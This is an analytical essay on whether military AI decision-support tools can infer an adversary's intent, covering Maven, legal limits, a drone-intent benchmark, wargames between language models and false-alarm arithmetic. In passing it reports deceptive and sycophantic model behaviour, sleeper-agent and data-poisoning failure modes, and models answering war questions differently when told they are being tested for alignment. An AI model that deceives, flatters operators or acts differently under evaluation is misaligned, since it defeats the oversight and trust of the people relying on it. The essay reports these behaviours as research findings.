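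Both examples come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Palantir built the Maven Smart System for the US military to fuse intelligence feeds and support targeting and planning. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven day-to-day, recalls that before such tools his colleagues spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. That is 18 minutes of analysis in a ten-hour shift. If software halved the time spent collecting, analysts would have more than five hours for analysis.

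In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson traces the project to frustrations in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States had enormous firepower but could not always put it in the right place. Cukor's motives came from his experience as an intelligence officer at the time, when he could not reliably retrieve basic records about the roadside bombs that were killing American troops.

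Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret what an adversary intends and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe a system that would alert a regional commander to unusual adversary behaviour, assess the risk and suggest ways to deter an attack. They note that software can find patterns people miss and does not need sleep. They also cite mistakes by large human staffs, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. These cases show that people can misidentify targets, but not that software judges intent any better.

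Official statements mostly emphasize speed. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that AI that can fuse information can lift the "fog of war". A Russian statement goes much further and expresses hope for "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment" and removing the human factor altogether.

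The more modest argument, which is also more persuasive, is that even a system that makes many mistakes can be worth having if it directs analysts to pictures they would otherwise never have opened. Without the software, most of a commander's data goes unread, and an attack visible in an unread picture is missed just as surely as one that an algorithm overlooks.

### The comparison of 20 people with 2,000

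The best-known evidence for speed comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. The corps developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill of the corps told a conference in August 2024 that the exercises began as a way to find possible targets with AI and pass them digitally to a firing unit (MeriTalk, 2024).

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The older cell handled targets that had to be struck quickly, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

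It is less clear who measured this and how. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and credit the analysis to CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. CSIS links it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Probasco does not define "performance" in the comparison, or state how many targets each cell handled and how often each was wrong.

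The conditions also differed, since the 2003 cell worked in a war, whereas Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Satellites and communications improved over the two decades between the cells, so the software may not account for all of the reduction in staff. But the reduction was a hundredfold, so there would probably still be a real gain after a generous allowance for these differences.

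That gain is in targeting, however. Participants find possible targets, identify and locate them, remove those they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. Much of this work is identifying objects and moving requests through a chain of approval. Nobody in the cell has to decide whether a ship that has not fired is about to. The comparison suggests that software can speed up a headquarters, but it provides no evidence about judging an adversary's intent.

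### Bounded use

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) open *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* with the story of King Croesus. An oracle told him that if he attacked Persia, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. They think decision-support systems can help commanders a great deal, as long as commanders know what the output covers. They propose checking a system's scope, data and operators before relying on it.

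Tools with a narrow scope can be tested. For example, some work out which areas a sniper can see from a given point, and engineers can check the answer on the ground. But a tool may fail in a new setting. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston would not necessarily find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Probasco and colleagues are especially wary of chat assistants that vendors present as an all-purpose "battle buddy". In some demonstrations, one assistant identifies enemy units, looks up facts, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to a drone. A user who types all these requests into the same box cannot tell which tasks anyone has tested.

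The data must support the specific conclusion the system draws. Weather forecasters have vast numbers of measurements from the same atmosphere they want to predict and a good understanding of the physics, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. A model that predicts uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases to learn from. Militaries face the same scarcity because adversaries hide their most valuable capabilities, which are often rare to begin with. The data can also be lopsided, as when one sensor sends so many reports from a single area that the area looks more important than it is.

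Simulation can fill such gaps only where engineers can check it against reality. The 4,000 simulated flights that Bhutia and colleagues used could show how fast a bomber turns, once someone had compared them with real flights, but not why its pilot turned. Probasco and colleagues, citing a 2022 literature review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada, write that few tactical or operational military models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

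The people using the system need testing too. Probasco and colleagues, citing work by Lauren Kahn, warn that untrained users are prone to automation bias. The wording of the output can reduce or worsen this bias. A screen might show "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it might report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of the past cases with the same three indicators. The second version shows what the software counted, so the user can ask how many cases there were and whether the present one resembles them.

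In practice, this view leads to a system of permissions. Commanders would authorise a tool for particular places, times and tasks, much as they already adjust weapons settings and rules of engagement, and would withdraw permission when conditions changed. Operators would have to qualify, by formal examination if they work on lethal decisions, and units would need regular recertification. Each unit would have an AI safety officer, whose duties would include recording failures. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, by the same four researchers and published by CSET in 2025, develops the argument and adds that commanders should prepare their forces to adjust the software's settings as the situation and their tolerance for risk change.

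There is some evidence that soldiers can work this way. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, they noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and developers improved it. Probasco reports that on other occasions operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. Those soldiers could compare the algorithm's labels with the pictures, but an error about intent is much harder to see. Bounded use depends on testing, and intent is the hardest output to test because a crew that shoots down an aircraft it judged hostile may never learn what the pilot was going to do.

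### Doubt about the inference

The more sceptical argument rests on the uncertainty that more data cannot remove, which Probasco and colleagues explain with a coin. Suppose someone estimates a coin's probability of heads, *p*, from *n* flips. The standard error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a fair coin, the standard error of the estimated probability of heads is 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000, so the estimate keeps improving. The variance of the next flip stays at *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25, no matter how many flips came before. The observer can become almost certain that the probability is 50% and still not know how the next flip will land.

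An enemy's next move is harder to predict than a coin toss because the enemy can react to the prediction. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors, where an opponent who learns that you expect rock will stop playing rock. Pilots who know how the other side's software works can likewise change how they fly. The ICRC warns that adversaries who deliberately act unpredictably and deceptively can quickly make training data obsolete. A military may therefore have the least useful data about the opponents it most wants to understand.

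This argument rules out certainty, but estimates can still be useful, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. Uncertainty about intent is most like that of a coin in the air when a government has not yet made up its mind. Once it has decided, there is a fact to discover, and the more serious difficulties are deception and the shortage of comparable cases.

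Relying on software also adds a new uncertainty for leaders. CSET has examined scenarios in which leaders use AI to learn an adversary's intentions and must then consider how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did. An insecure or badly trained system could give them false information and cause unintended escalation. If they discovered that an enemy had tampered with the system, they might doubt that their most important weapons would work or survive, and escalate deliberately if war seemed close.

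*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how systems built on the most advanced general-purpose models might fail.

| Source of failure | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy interference | Data poisoning | Corrupted training data teach the model errors that are hard to detect |
| | Manipulated inputs | Spoofed sensor data cause it to misidentify a target or misjudge a situation |
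| | Sleeper agents | It behaves normally in tests and acts against its operators when a trigger appears |
| Misalignment (the system pursues something its operators did not intend) | Specification gaming | It favours low-value targets because they are easy to confirm |
| | Goal misgeneralisation | After training to follow doctrine, it does badly against irregular tactics |
| | Sycophancy | It tells operators what they want to hear |
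| | Escalation bias | It recommends escalation because it gives too little weight to political consequences |
| Users and institutions | Automation bias | Operators trust the output too much and check it too little |
| | Confirmation bias | They accept an output more readily when it fits what they expected |
| | Cognitive offloading | They leave the reasoning to the system |
| | Deskilling | They lose the ability to make the assessment themselves |

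Researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments with advanced models, including simulated nuclear crises in which language models tended to escalate under time pressure. These experiments make the failures plausible in military systems but do not establish how often they would occur. Some of the failures also do not affect every method described earlier. Spoofed signals can deceive any fusion system, even one with no machine learning, but sycophancy does not affect a Kalman filter. Sycophancy may be the most troublesome failure when estimating intent. If a commander who already suspects an attack asks a language model whether the evidence points to one, the model might repeat that suspicion as its assessment.

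Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not want militaries to give up such systems. They ask for more testing, better security, training for operators and commanders, and purchasing standards that require a readable record of the system's reasoning. They also want a named person to be accountable for each engagement. Supporters of bounded use propose similar measures, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry more that testing will miss faults.

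### Legal limits

The ICRC holds that people must make some judgements themselves, however good the software becomes. The laws of war require those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to determine whether a person or object is a lawful target, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They may use software to inform these decisions, but they cannot hand over the decision or the responsibility for it. The ICRC bases this argument on existing law, so it does not require a new treaty.

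The same law gives commanders a reason to use the systems, because it requires them to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and to assess the information available to them. A good decision-support system can help with both. But the ICRC considers it unlikely that relying on a single system's output would satisfy the duty to assess all the information. Users must be able to understand the output, challenge it, check it against another source, and disregard it. They also need time, and armies already recognise slowing down an operation, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian deaths.

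Most of the ICRC's examples concern the choice of targets during a war. The decision to use force in the first place raises a separate legal problem that is closer to hostile intent. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses "putative self-defence", in which a state responds with force because it honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can justify the response, and have debated this mainly in relation to cyberattacks. A false warning from an AI system would raise the same question, with far worse consequences if the warning concerned nuclear missiles.

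Amoroso and colleagues also challenge the claim that AI gives leaders more time, because checking a system's warning can take longer than the time it saves. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. A system with excellent average accuracy can still produce a rare false alarm, and it can make mistakes that no human observer would make, so a responsible staff has to check its report. If software reports a launch in two minutes where the old process took ten, but the additional checks take nine minutes, leaders have one minute less than before. Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements of how long such checks would take, and a careful staff would also check a warning from an older system. Their argument therefore depends on the new system needing more checking than the old one, which is plausible for an opaque model but not certain.

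Amoroso and colleagues also worry about time pressure that militaries create for themselves when commanders expect staff to approve recommendations as fast as the machine produces them. They cite press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza as an example. To prevent this, they would require that people have the means to test whether the machine's perceptions are true, weigh its recommendations, foresee the likely effects and reject bad advice. They would put this standard into a binding treaty, but they doubt that the major powers will agree to one soon, so they would accept national military manuals as second best.

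Legal control also requires governments to know when they have used AI. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, a report on the American strikes in Iran, raises the possibility that the United States does not record its use of AI in individual strikes. Jessica Dorsey, who studies the law on targeting, told the reporters that a state is responsible for knowing whether it used AI in a strike. Without such a record, investigators of a strike like the one in Minab would struggle to establish whether software contributed to the error.

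### Where the views overlap and where they part

Apart from the Russian statement, everyone quoted here wants a person to make the final decision. Cooper praised the speed of AI and said in the same statement that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The ICRC accepts that software may help commanders protect civilians, and supporters of speed agree that people should check the software's labels. Probasco praises Maven's handling of targets in one paper and warns against using battlefield oracles to predict human behaviour in another. Her positions are consistent because they concern different tasks.

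The disagreement about whether behaviour reveals intent is partly a disagreement about which behaviour to consider. Batir expects language models to help because an adversary's preparations leave patterns across thousands of detections. Sceptics reply that a bluff or an exercise can leave the same patterns. To settle this, researchers would need to test a system on cases where evidence other than people's movements shows what they intended.

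How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. If software marks a harmless lorry in a satellite picture, an analyst loses a few seconds, but a false report of missiles could start a war. Commanders are used to acting on incomplete information. Colin Powell, the American general, advised deciding with between 40% and 70% of it, since waiting for more usually means deciding too late. This may be sensible for an officer moving a patrol closer to a suspicious ship, but Amoroso and colleagues would find it unacceptable for nuclear retaliation.

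All four groups give attribution the least attention, although responding quickly requires knowing quickly who acted and whether they meant to. Probasco and colleagues touch on it when they recommend that militaries publish some of their AI failures. They hope this would make it easier for rivals to explain that a malfunction was not an act of aggression. But the explanation helps only if the other side receives and believes it before responding. Faster sensor fusion can show sooner where a missile came from, but finding out who ordered the launch may take as long as before.

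The dispute over whether people correct the machine is as much about working conditions as about skill. CSIS reports that analysts can review Maven's labels quickly and easily, and the soldiers who switched off failing algorithms evidently did not trust them blindly. Amoroso and colleagues point to the incentives in a real command, where an officer who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the system.

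The sharpest disagreement is about whether oversight can remain effective as decisions speed up, since time saved on collecting data can be spent on thinking or on making more decisions. The ICRC wants it spent on thinking. Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, with each person deciding alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

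## Can a model tell intent from behaviour?

Researchers have tested whether models can infer intent from behaviour in two settings. Some simulate flights with a purpose they have chosen, then test whether software can identify that purpose from the movement. Others put language models in charge of rival states in a simulated crisis and check how well each model forecasts its opponent's next move. In both, the software does fairly well on straightforward behaviour and badly on behaviour that starts out looking like one thing and turns into another.

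### Drones flying unfamiliar tactics

A model can score highly because the test flights resemble the training flights. This is a risk when both come from one simulation, as in the work of Bhutia and colleagues. *AeroIntent* is a harder test. Its 990 simulated drone flights come from 22 "trajectory programs", scripts that each define a pattern of movement. Each program serves one of five intents, and its flights are labelled with that intent.

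For each test, the researchers set aside one whole program per intent and train the software on the others, so it has to recognise, for example, a strike flown in a way that was not in its training data. They do this three times, with a new draw of programs each time, which gives 135 test results per intent.

Every program runs in three landscapes with 15 versions of the drone: three airframes, each carrying nothing, a box, a bomb, a gun or a missile. Since a drone with a bomb is as likely to be passing through as attacking, the payload gives no clue to intent. This makes the benchmark a purer test of behaviour than the work of Teng and colleagues, whose inputs included a score for combat capability. It is also less realistic, because few people would arm a drone without intending to attack.

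The researchers also built a model, AeroMIR, which turns each flight into a prompt for a small language model that accepts images. The prompt contains 30 radar readings, one camera picture, the location of the site under protection, definitions of the five intents and some computed summaries of the movement. One summary is path efficiency:

path efficiency = *D* / *S*

where *D* is the straight-line distance from the first reading to the last and *S* is the length of the path flown. A drone that flies 300 metres and ends up 240 metres from where it started scores 0.8. A direct attack run scores close to 1, and a full orbit close to 0. Another summary is radial velocity, the part of the drone's velocity that points away from the site:

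*v*ᵣ = (**p** − **a**) · **v** / |**p** − **a**|

Here **p** is the drone's position, **a** is the site and **v** is the velocity. A negative value means that the drone is approaching.

AeroMIR identified the right intent in 71.6% of flights. Its macro-F1 score was 69.8. For each intent, this score combines the share of its flights that the model found with the share of the model's labels for that intent that were correct. It then averages the five intents equally, so a failure on any one of them clearly lowers the score. The best model that used only radar tracks had an accuracy of 67.9% and a macro-F1 of 62.1, and a simple combination of radar and camera had 58.2% and 50.5. The same language model without training on the task was right in 20.2% of flights, about what guessing would give, even though its input included the payload.

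AeroMIR beats the radar-only model by 7.8 points on macro-F1 but only 3.7 on accuracy. Both models' accuracy varied by about five points between the three draws, so the accuracy lead could easily change with other programs. AeroMIR also received timestamps and signs of missing data that the radar-only models did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the camera's value.

The results for each intent are more revealing than the averages. (The figures for escape follow from the others and the overall accuracy, since each test had equal numbers of every intent.)

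| Intent | What the drone does | Programs | Training flights per run | Recognised by AeroMIR | Recognised by best radar-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | crosses the area | 6 | 180 | 94% | 76% |
| Reconnaissance | keeps a position from which to observe | 6 | 180 | 72% | 99% |
| Probe | tests a boundary without committing to impact | 3 | 45 | 24% | 3% |
| Strike | converges on the target | 5 | 135 | 94% | 89% |
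| Escape | withdraws | 2 | 36 | 73% | 73% |

AeroMIR recognised 33 of the 135 probes, and the radar-only model recognised 4. The 102 probes AeroMIR missed account for more than half of its 192 errors. Probes are also the flights that matter most for judging hostile intent, because they begin with an approach, as strikes do, and the difference is whether the drone carries on. A commander who mistakes a probe for a strike may shoot at a drone that was about to turn back, while one who mistakes it for a harmless transit will not notice that somebody is testing the defences.

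A shortage of examples partly explains AeroMIR's poor results on probes. Of the three probe programs, one was set aside for testing and another for tuning, so the model learned what a probe looks like from only one. Training on more programs might well help. But AeroMIR also learned escape from a single program, with fewer flights, and still recognised 73% of escapes. A more likely reason for the difference is that a fast departure is distinctive, whereas a probe shares most of its course with flights that have other intents.

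### Gaps and early warnings

A warship's crew needs an answer before the flight is over, and radar coverage is rarely complete. The researchers therefore cut off the radar readings early in one set of tests and removed a continuous stretch of them in another. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Radar history available | AeroMIR | Best radar-only model |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of readings | 44.4 | 47.3 |
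| First half | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| First three quarters | 67.0 | 57.1 |
| All readings | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| All except a gap of 40% of the recording | 59.5 | 53.2 |

If these scores carried over to the earlier warship example, the software would be weakest during the first of the four minutes and would get close to its best with one minute left. The scores for gaps are probably too high, since the camera pictures stayed clean throughout. In fog or at night, a crew could lose both sources.

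The simulator also handled some of the hardest parts of the task. It identified which radar returns came from the drone, so the software never had to separate them from clutter or from a second aircraft. The software also had the location of the protected site in advance, whereas the crew of a ship in a convoy may not know which vessel an aircraft is heading for.

AeroMIR doesn't give a usable probability, even when its answer is correct. It scores each label by the probability the language model assigns to its words, then picks the label with the highest score. *AeroIntent* states that these scores rank the intents and do not measure risk. If "strike" scores slightly higher than "probe", the software reports a strike, but nobody knows how often flights with that score are strikes. To find out, developers would have to collect many flights with similar scores and count how many were strikes.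 The result would hold only for the mix of flights they had collected.

### Who says what the pilot intended?

The researchers know what each drone in the benchmark was doing because a programmer recorded it before the flight. Nobody has such a record for a foreign pilot, so developers who want to train or test software on real encounters must get their labels from other sources, and all the available ones are flawed.

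Developers can ask experts to label the recordings, but software trained on those labels also learns the experts' mistakes, such as some naval officers' habit of explaining away data that do not fit their first guess.

Developers can instead label each encounter by its outcome. The outcome depends on the defender as well as the pilot, so this label is less objective than it looks. Suppose a pilot sets out to attack a ship but turns for home when the ship's fire-control radar locks on. The record shows only that an aircraft approached and left, so developers label the encounter a probe. Navies that deter more attacks this way will therefore have fewer encounters labelled as attacks.

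Incorrect labels also distort the scores. If one in five flights labelled as probes was an attack that the pilot called off, a model that always judged intent correctly would score 80% on those flights, while a model that had learned the labellers' habits could score 100%.

Some encounters have no single right label. A pilot may have orders to attack only if the ship's radars are off, or to wait for a signal. Until the condition is met, the intent is conditional, and "strike" and "probe" both accurately describe the flight. The best evidence in such cases is the orders themselves, but governments may release them only decades later, if at all.

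### Feints, and what limits them

The pilot controls many of the cues that AeroMIR uses, such as how directly the drone approaches, whether it hovers and how straight its last stretch is. An attacker who knew this could circle like a surveillance drone, or follow a route that passes near the target, and turn in late. The drones in *AeroIntent* follow fixed scripts and do not react to the software, so its scores do not reflect any drop in performance from such tactics. The result for probes suggests that the drop could be large, because approaches that break off were hard to recognise even when nobody was trying to deceive the software.

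Adding a "feint" label, as Teng and colleagues did, helps only if feints look different from attacks. Clumsy feints do, but a perfect one would match a real attack in every measurement until the pilot turned away.

Repeated feints can also make a defender less wary. Suppose a staff has seen ten close approaches, one of which was an attack. The other side then flies 30 more and turns back each time. The staff, or software that learns from outcomes, has now seen one attack in 40 approaches and will put the chance that the next one is an attack at 2.5%, down from 10%. If the adversary flew those 30 approaches to produce this effect, the next may be the most dangerous of all. Falsified position signals provide further disguise at sea.

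A good reply is that physics limits disguise, because an aircraft has to fly to a ship to bomb it. Suppose an attacker flying at 250 metres a second hides in an airline route that passes 20 kilometres from the warship. When it turns towards the ship, the crew still has 80 seconds, down from four minutes. Longer-range weapons weaken this reply, because an aircraft carrying a missile with a range of 30 kilometres can fire from the airline route without making a suspicious turn.

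Logistics limit how well an army can disguise a planned invasion. It can't invade without supplies near the border, and a large force is hard to hide from satellites. An exercise can require the same preparations, so their absence is more informative than their presence. If the fuel is still hundreds of kilometres away, an invasion tomorrow is unlikely, whatever the government wants. Software that tracks military movements may therefore be more reliable at ruling out an imminent attack than at predicting one.

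### Language models forecasting an opponent

In a crisis between states, a planner has to interpret threats, promises and each side's record of keeping its word, as well as movement. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested how language models handle such material. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

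Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model first wrote an assessment of the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then announced a move and chose the move it would actually make, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these actions, but Payne gave each one a value for analysis: 80 for major conventional operations, 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for limited nuclear use and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

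Comparing the forecasts with what the opponents did gives a direct measure of how well each model anticipated the other side.

| Forecasting model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts too low by 200 points or more | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | overestimates by 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | underestimates by 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | overestimates by 55 |

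Payne's view that the models are generally accurate may be generous, because a forecast within 50 points can still be wrong about something important. A model that expected major conventional operations when the opponent moved to nuclear signalling was off by only 45 points. The figures also compare the models only with each other. A simple rule such as "the opponent will repeat its last move" might do about as well in a game where many turns change little.

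The worst forecasting failures came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without one and lost all four against other models, but when there was a deadline it escalated sharply as time ran out and won six of eight. In one 20-turn game, it held back for 18 turns and more than once threatened stronger action than it took. On the 19th, Gemini cited these empty threats and forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still forecast only a threat. Claude made a similar error when it was close to victory with one turn left, mistaking GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness.

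Gemini and Claude had interpreted the opponent's past behaviour correctly, but the incentives had changed. A side has much less reason to wait when it is about to lose for good than when it is losing slowly. The deadline was available to all players, so both models had the information they needed, but they gave more weight to the opponent's past behaviour than to its current position. As Payne acknowledges, the deadline games also used different scenarios from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole change in GPT-5.2's play.

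The games also show how hard it is to interpret a gap between words and actions. When Claude took moderately escalatory steps, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2's assessment attributed this to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude could not judge or control its own escalation. Payne thinks Claude was deliberately deceiving its opponent, partly because of the reasons it wrote in private. But a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, so the label problem remains even when researchers can read everything the "leader" wrote.

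Accidents made an opponent's intent even harder to judge. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. Only that side knew about the accident, so its opponent could not tell the more severe action from a deliberate one.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the tournament's accidents could only make things worse. Accidents caused two of its three strategic nuclear wars, including the one that followed GPT-5.2's move on the 19th turn. This is a sound objection to headlines about how readily the models started nuclear wars. It matters less for the forecasts, because Gemini was badly wrong even about the move GPT-5.2 chose before the accident. But accidents may have inflated the average forecast errors, since a forecast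 could match the opponent's choice and still miss the action that replaced it.

### From simulated leaders to real ones

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between language models produce data about language models. Wargames with human players are useful because officers and officials bring their professional habits, tolerance for risk and the pressures of working in a team. Without human players, the game no longer shows how people behave in a crisis.

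This applies especially to reading intent. When Claude forecasts GPT-5.2's next move in Payne's game, both models have learned from much of the same kind of text, including the classic works on nuclear strategy. Each may therefore be easier for the other to predict than a human leader who is tired, frightened or worried about a coup. Panda and Reddie add that published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. If they are right, a model trained on such material may overestimate how aggressive real adversaries are. The rules of Payne's game also reward aggression, because the side that escalates further on a turn gains territory.

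Other recent studies test what models would do themselves, not how they interpret someone else. In wargame studies from 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured how often models chose civilian targets. These studies show how stable a model's judgements are when the facts stay the same, but they can't show whether it judges intent correctly.

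Models often give different answers when asked the same question more than once. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked each question five times with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An intelligence officer who asked such a model only once would not know whether it would answer differently on another run.

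The models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, but in about 10% when advising the United States, in scenarios that were identical except for the country's name. This difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and some responses for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But if the country's name also affects how models assess an adversary, their judgement of its intent may rest partly on assumptions about the country rather than on its behaviour. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

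Telling models that they are being tested also changes their answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including several released this year, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 when it was added. The sentence is blunter than anything in a normal exercise, and the scenarios were only a few lines long. Still, a military that uses a model to play the enemy in a simulation can't assume that the model would weigh the facts the same way under a different prompt, let alone that a real enemy would.

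Failures in simulation are therefore more informative than successes. If software misses most probes when the tracks are clean and nobody is trying to fool it, there is little reason to expect it to do better at sea, at least until someone trains it on more varied examples. A high score shows only that the software can recover purposes that a programmer or other software built into the simulation.

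### A test on encounters with known answers

A blind test on recordings of real encounters would be the direct way to find out whether a model can tell intent from behaviour. Investigators would first have to establish what each pilot, captain or government intended from evidence other than movement, such as captured orders, interviews with the crew or opened archives. The developers would freeze their software before the test, and it would receive only the data that the defenders had at the time, cut off at several points before the outcome. The recordings should include many harmless encounters that looked threatening, such as lost crews and aircraft with broken transponders. Experienced officers should judge the same recordings, and investigators should also apply a simple rule to them, such as "anything closing fast is hostile", because software that does no better than the rule adds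 nothing.

The test should also reward honest probabilities. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of an attack and *o* is 1 if the contact was attacking and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. A system that gave a probability of 0.30 would score 0.09 if the aircraft turned out to be harmless and 0.49 if it was attacking. Over many encounters, a system that exaggerates its certainty does worse than one that admits doubt.

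Confirmed attacks are scarce, so a test of the software can only give an imprecise estimate of its accuracy. If it detected 18 out of 20 attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Language models are also hard to test on past crises because their training data includes accounts of what happened. A model given the messages of the Cuban missile crisis may draw on the known outcome instead of inferring what Khrushchev wanted. The test would need cases that were still secret when the model was trained, or that happened afterwards.

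Exercises with sealed orders could fill some of the gap. Aircrews would draw an order to attack, probe or pass by a ship, then fly real aircraft towards it. The people running the software would not see the orders until the end. The aircrews would know which cues the software uses and have an incentive to fool it. Such exercises would provide exact labels, real physics and human deception, but not the fear of a real battle or the politics of a decision to go to war. If the software could still separate attacks from probes with a minute to spare, sceptics would have much less reason to doubt it for aircraft approaching a ship. Commanders would do better to use it only for tracking and identification, and let the ship's crew judge intent, if it missed three probes in four, as AeroMIR did.

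## How often would a warning of attack be false?

A model could pass a blind test on real encounters and still produce warnings that are nearly all false. Attacks are rare, so a model that wrongly flags a small share of thousands of harmless aircraft produces more false alarms than correct warnings, even if it detects most of the few hostile ones.

### Ten attackers among 10,000 tracks

Suppose an air-defence network follows 10,000 tracks in a month and 10 of them are hostile, a base rate of 0.1%. Its software correctly classifies 93% of hostile tracks and 93% of harmless ones. These rates are assumed, although they match the overall accuracy on intent that Bhutia and colleagues reported from their simulation. The software flags about 9 of the 10 hostile tracks, but it also flags 7% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is 699. Only 1.3% of the 708 alarms are therefore for hostile tracks.

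Bayes' rule gives the general result:

*P*(hostile | alarm) = *s b* / [*s b* + *f* (1 − *b*)]

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of hostile tracks that the software flags and *f* is the share of harmless tracks that it flags. With *b* = 0.001, *s* = 0.93 and *f* = 0.07, the probability that a flagged track is hostile is 0.013, about one-seventieth of the 93% that people often infer from "93% accurate".

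The absence of an alarm is much more informative than an alarm. Only about one in 13,000 unflagged tracks is hostile, so the software is useful for deciding which tracks to ignore.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by *s* / *f*, the likelihood ratio, which is 13.3 here. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 75. If a war has started and one approaching aircraft in 20 is an attacker, the same alarm raises the probability that the track is hostile from 5% to 41%. Software that performed well in a war may therefore produce mostly false alarms in peacetime. Somebody also has to choose the base rate, and a staff that already expects an attack will choose a high one.

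### When a second sensor agrees

A second sensor with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's.

| Sensors flagging the track | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Chance that the track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.3 | 699 | 1.3% |
| Two | 8.6 | 49 | 15% |
| Three | 8.0 | 3.4 | 70% |

But a crew that waits for all three sensors will miss two of the ten attackers on average, while a crew that acts on one sensor will miss fewer than one.

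Independence means that when one sensor wrongly flags a harmless track, the others are no more likely than usual to flag it too. Independence often fails in practice. If an airliner's transponder breaks, every system that treats a missing reply as suspicious will flag the airliner. Suppose half of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second. Both sensors will then flag at least 350 harmless tracks, and only about 2% of the tracks they both flag will be hostile. If the sensors share all their errors, the figure stays at 1.3%, however many sensors the network adds.

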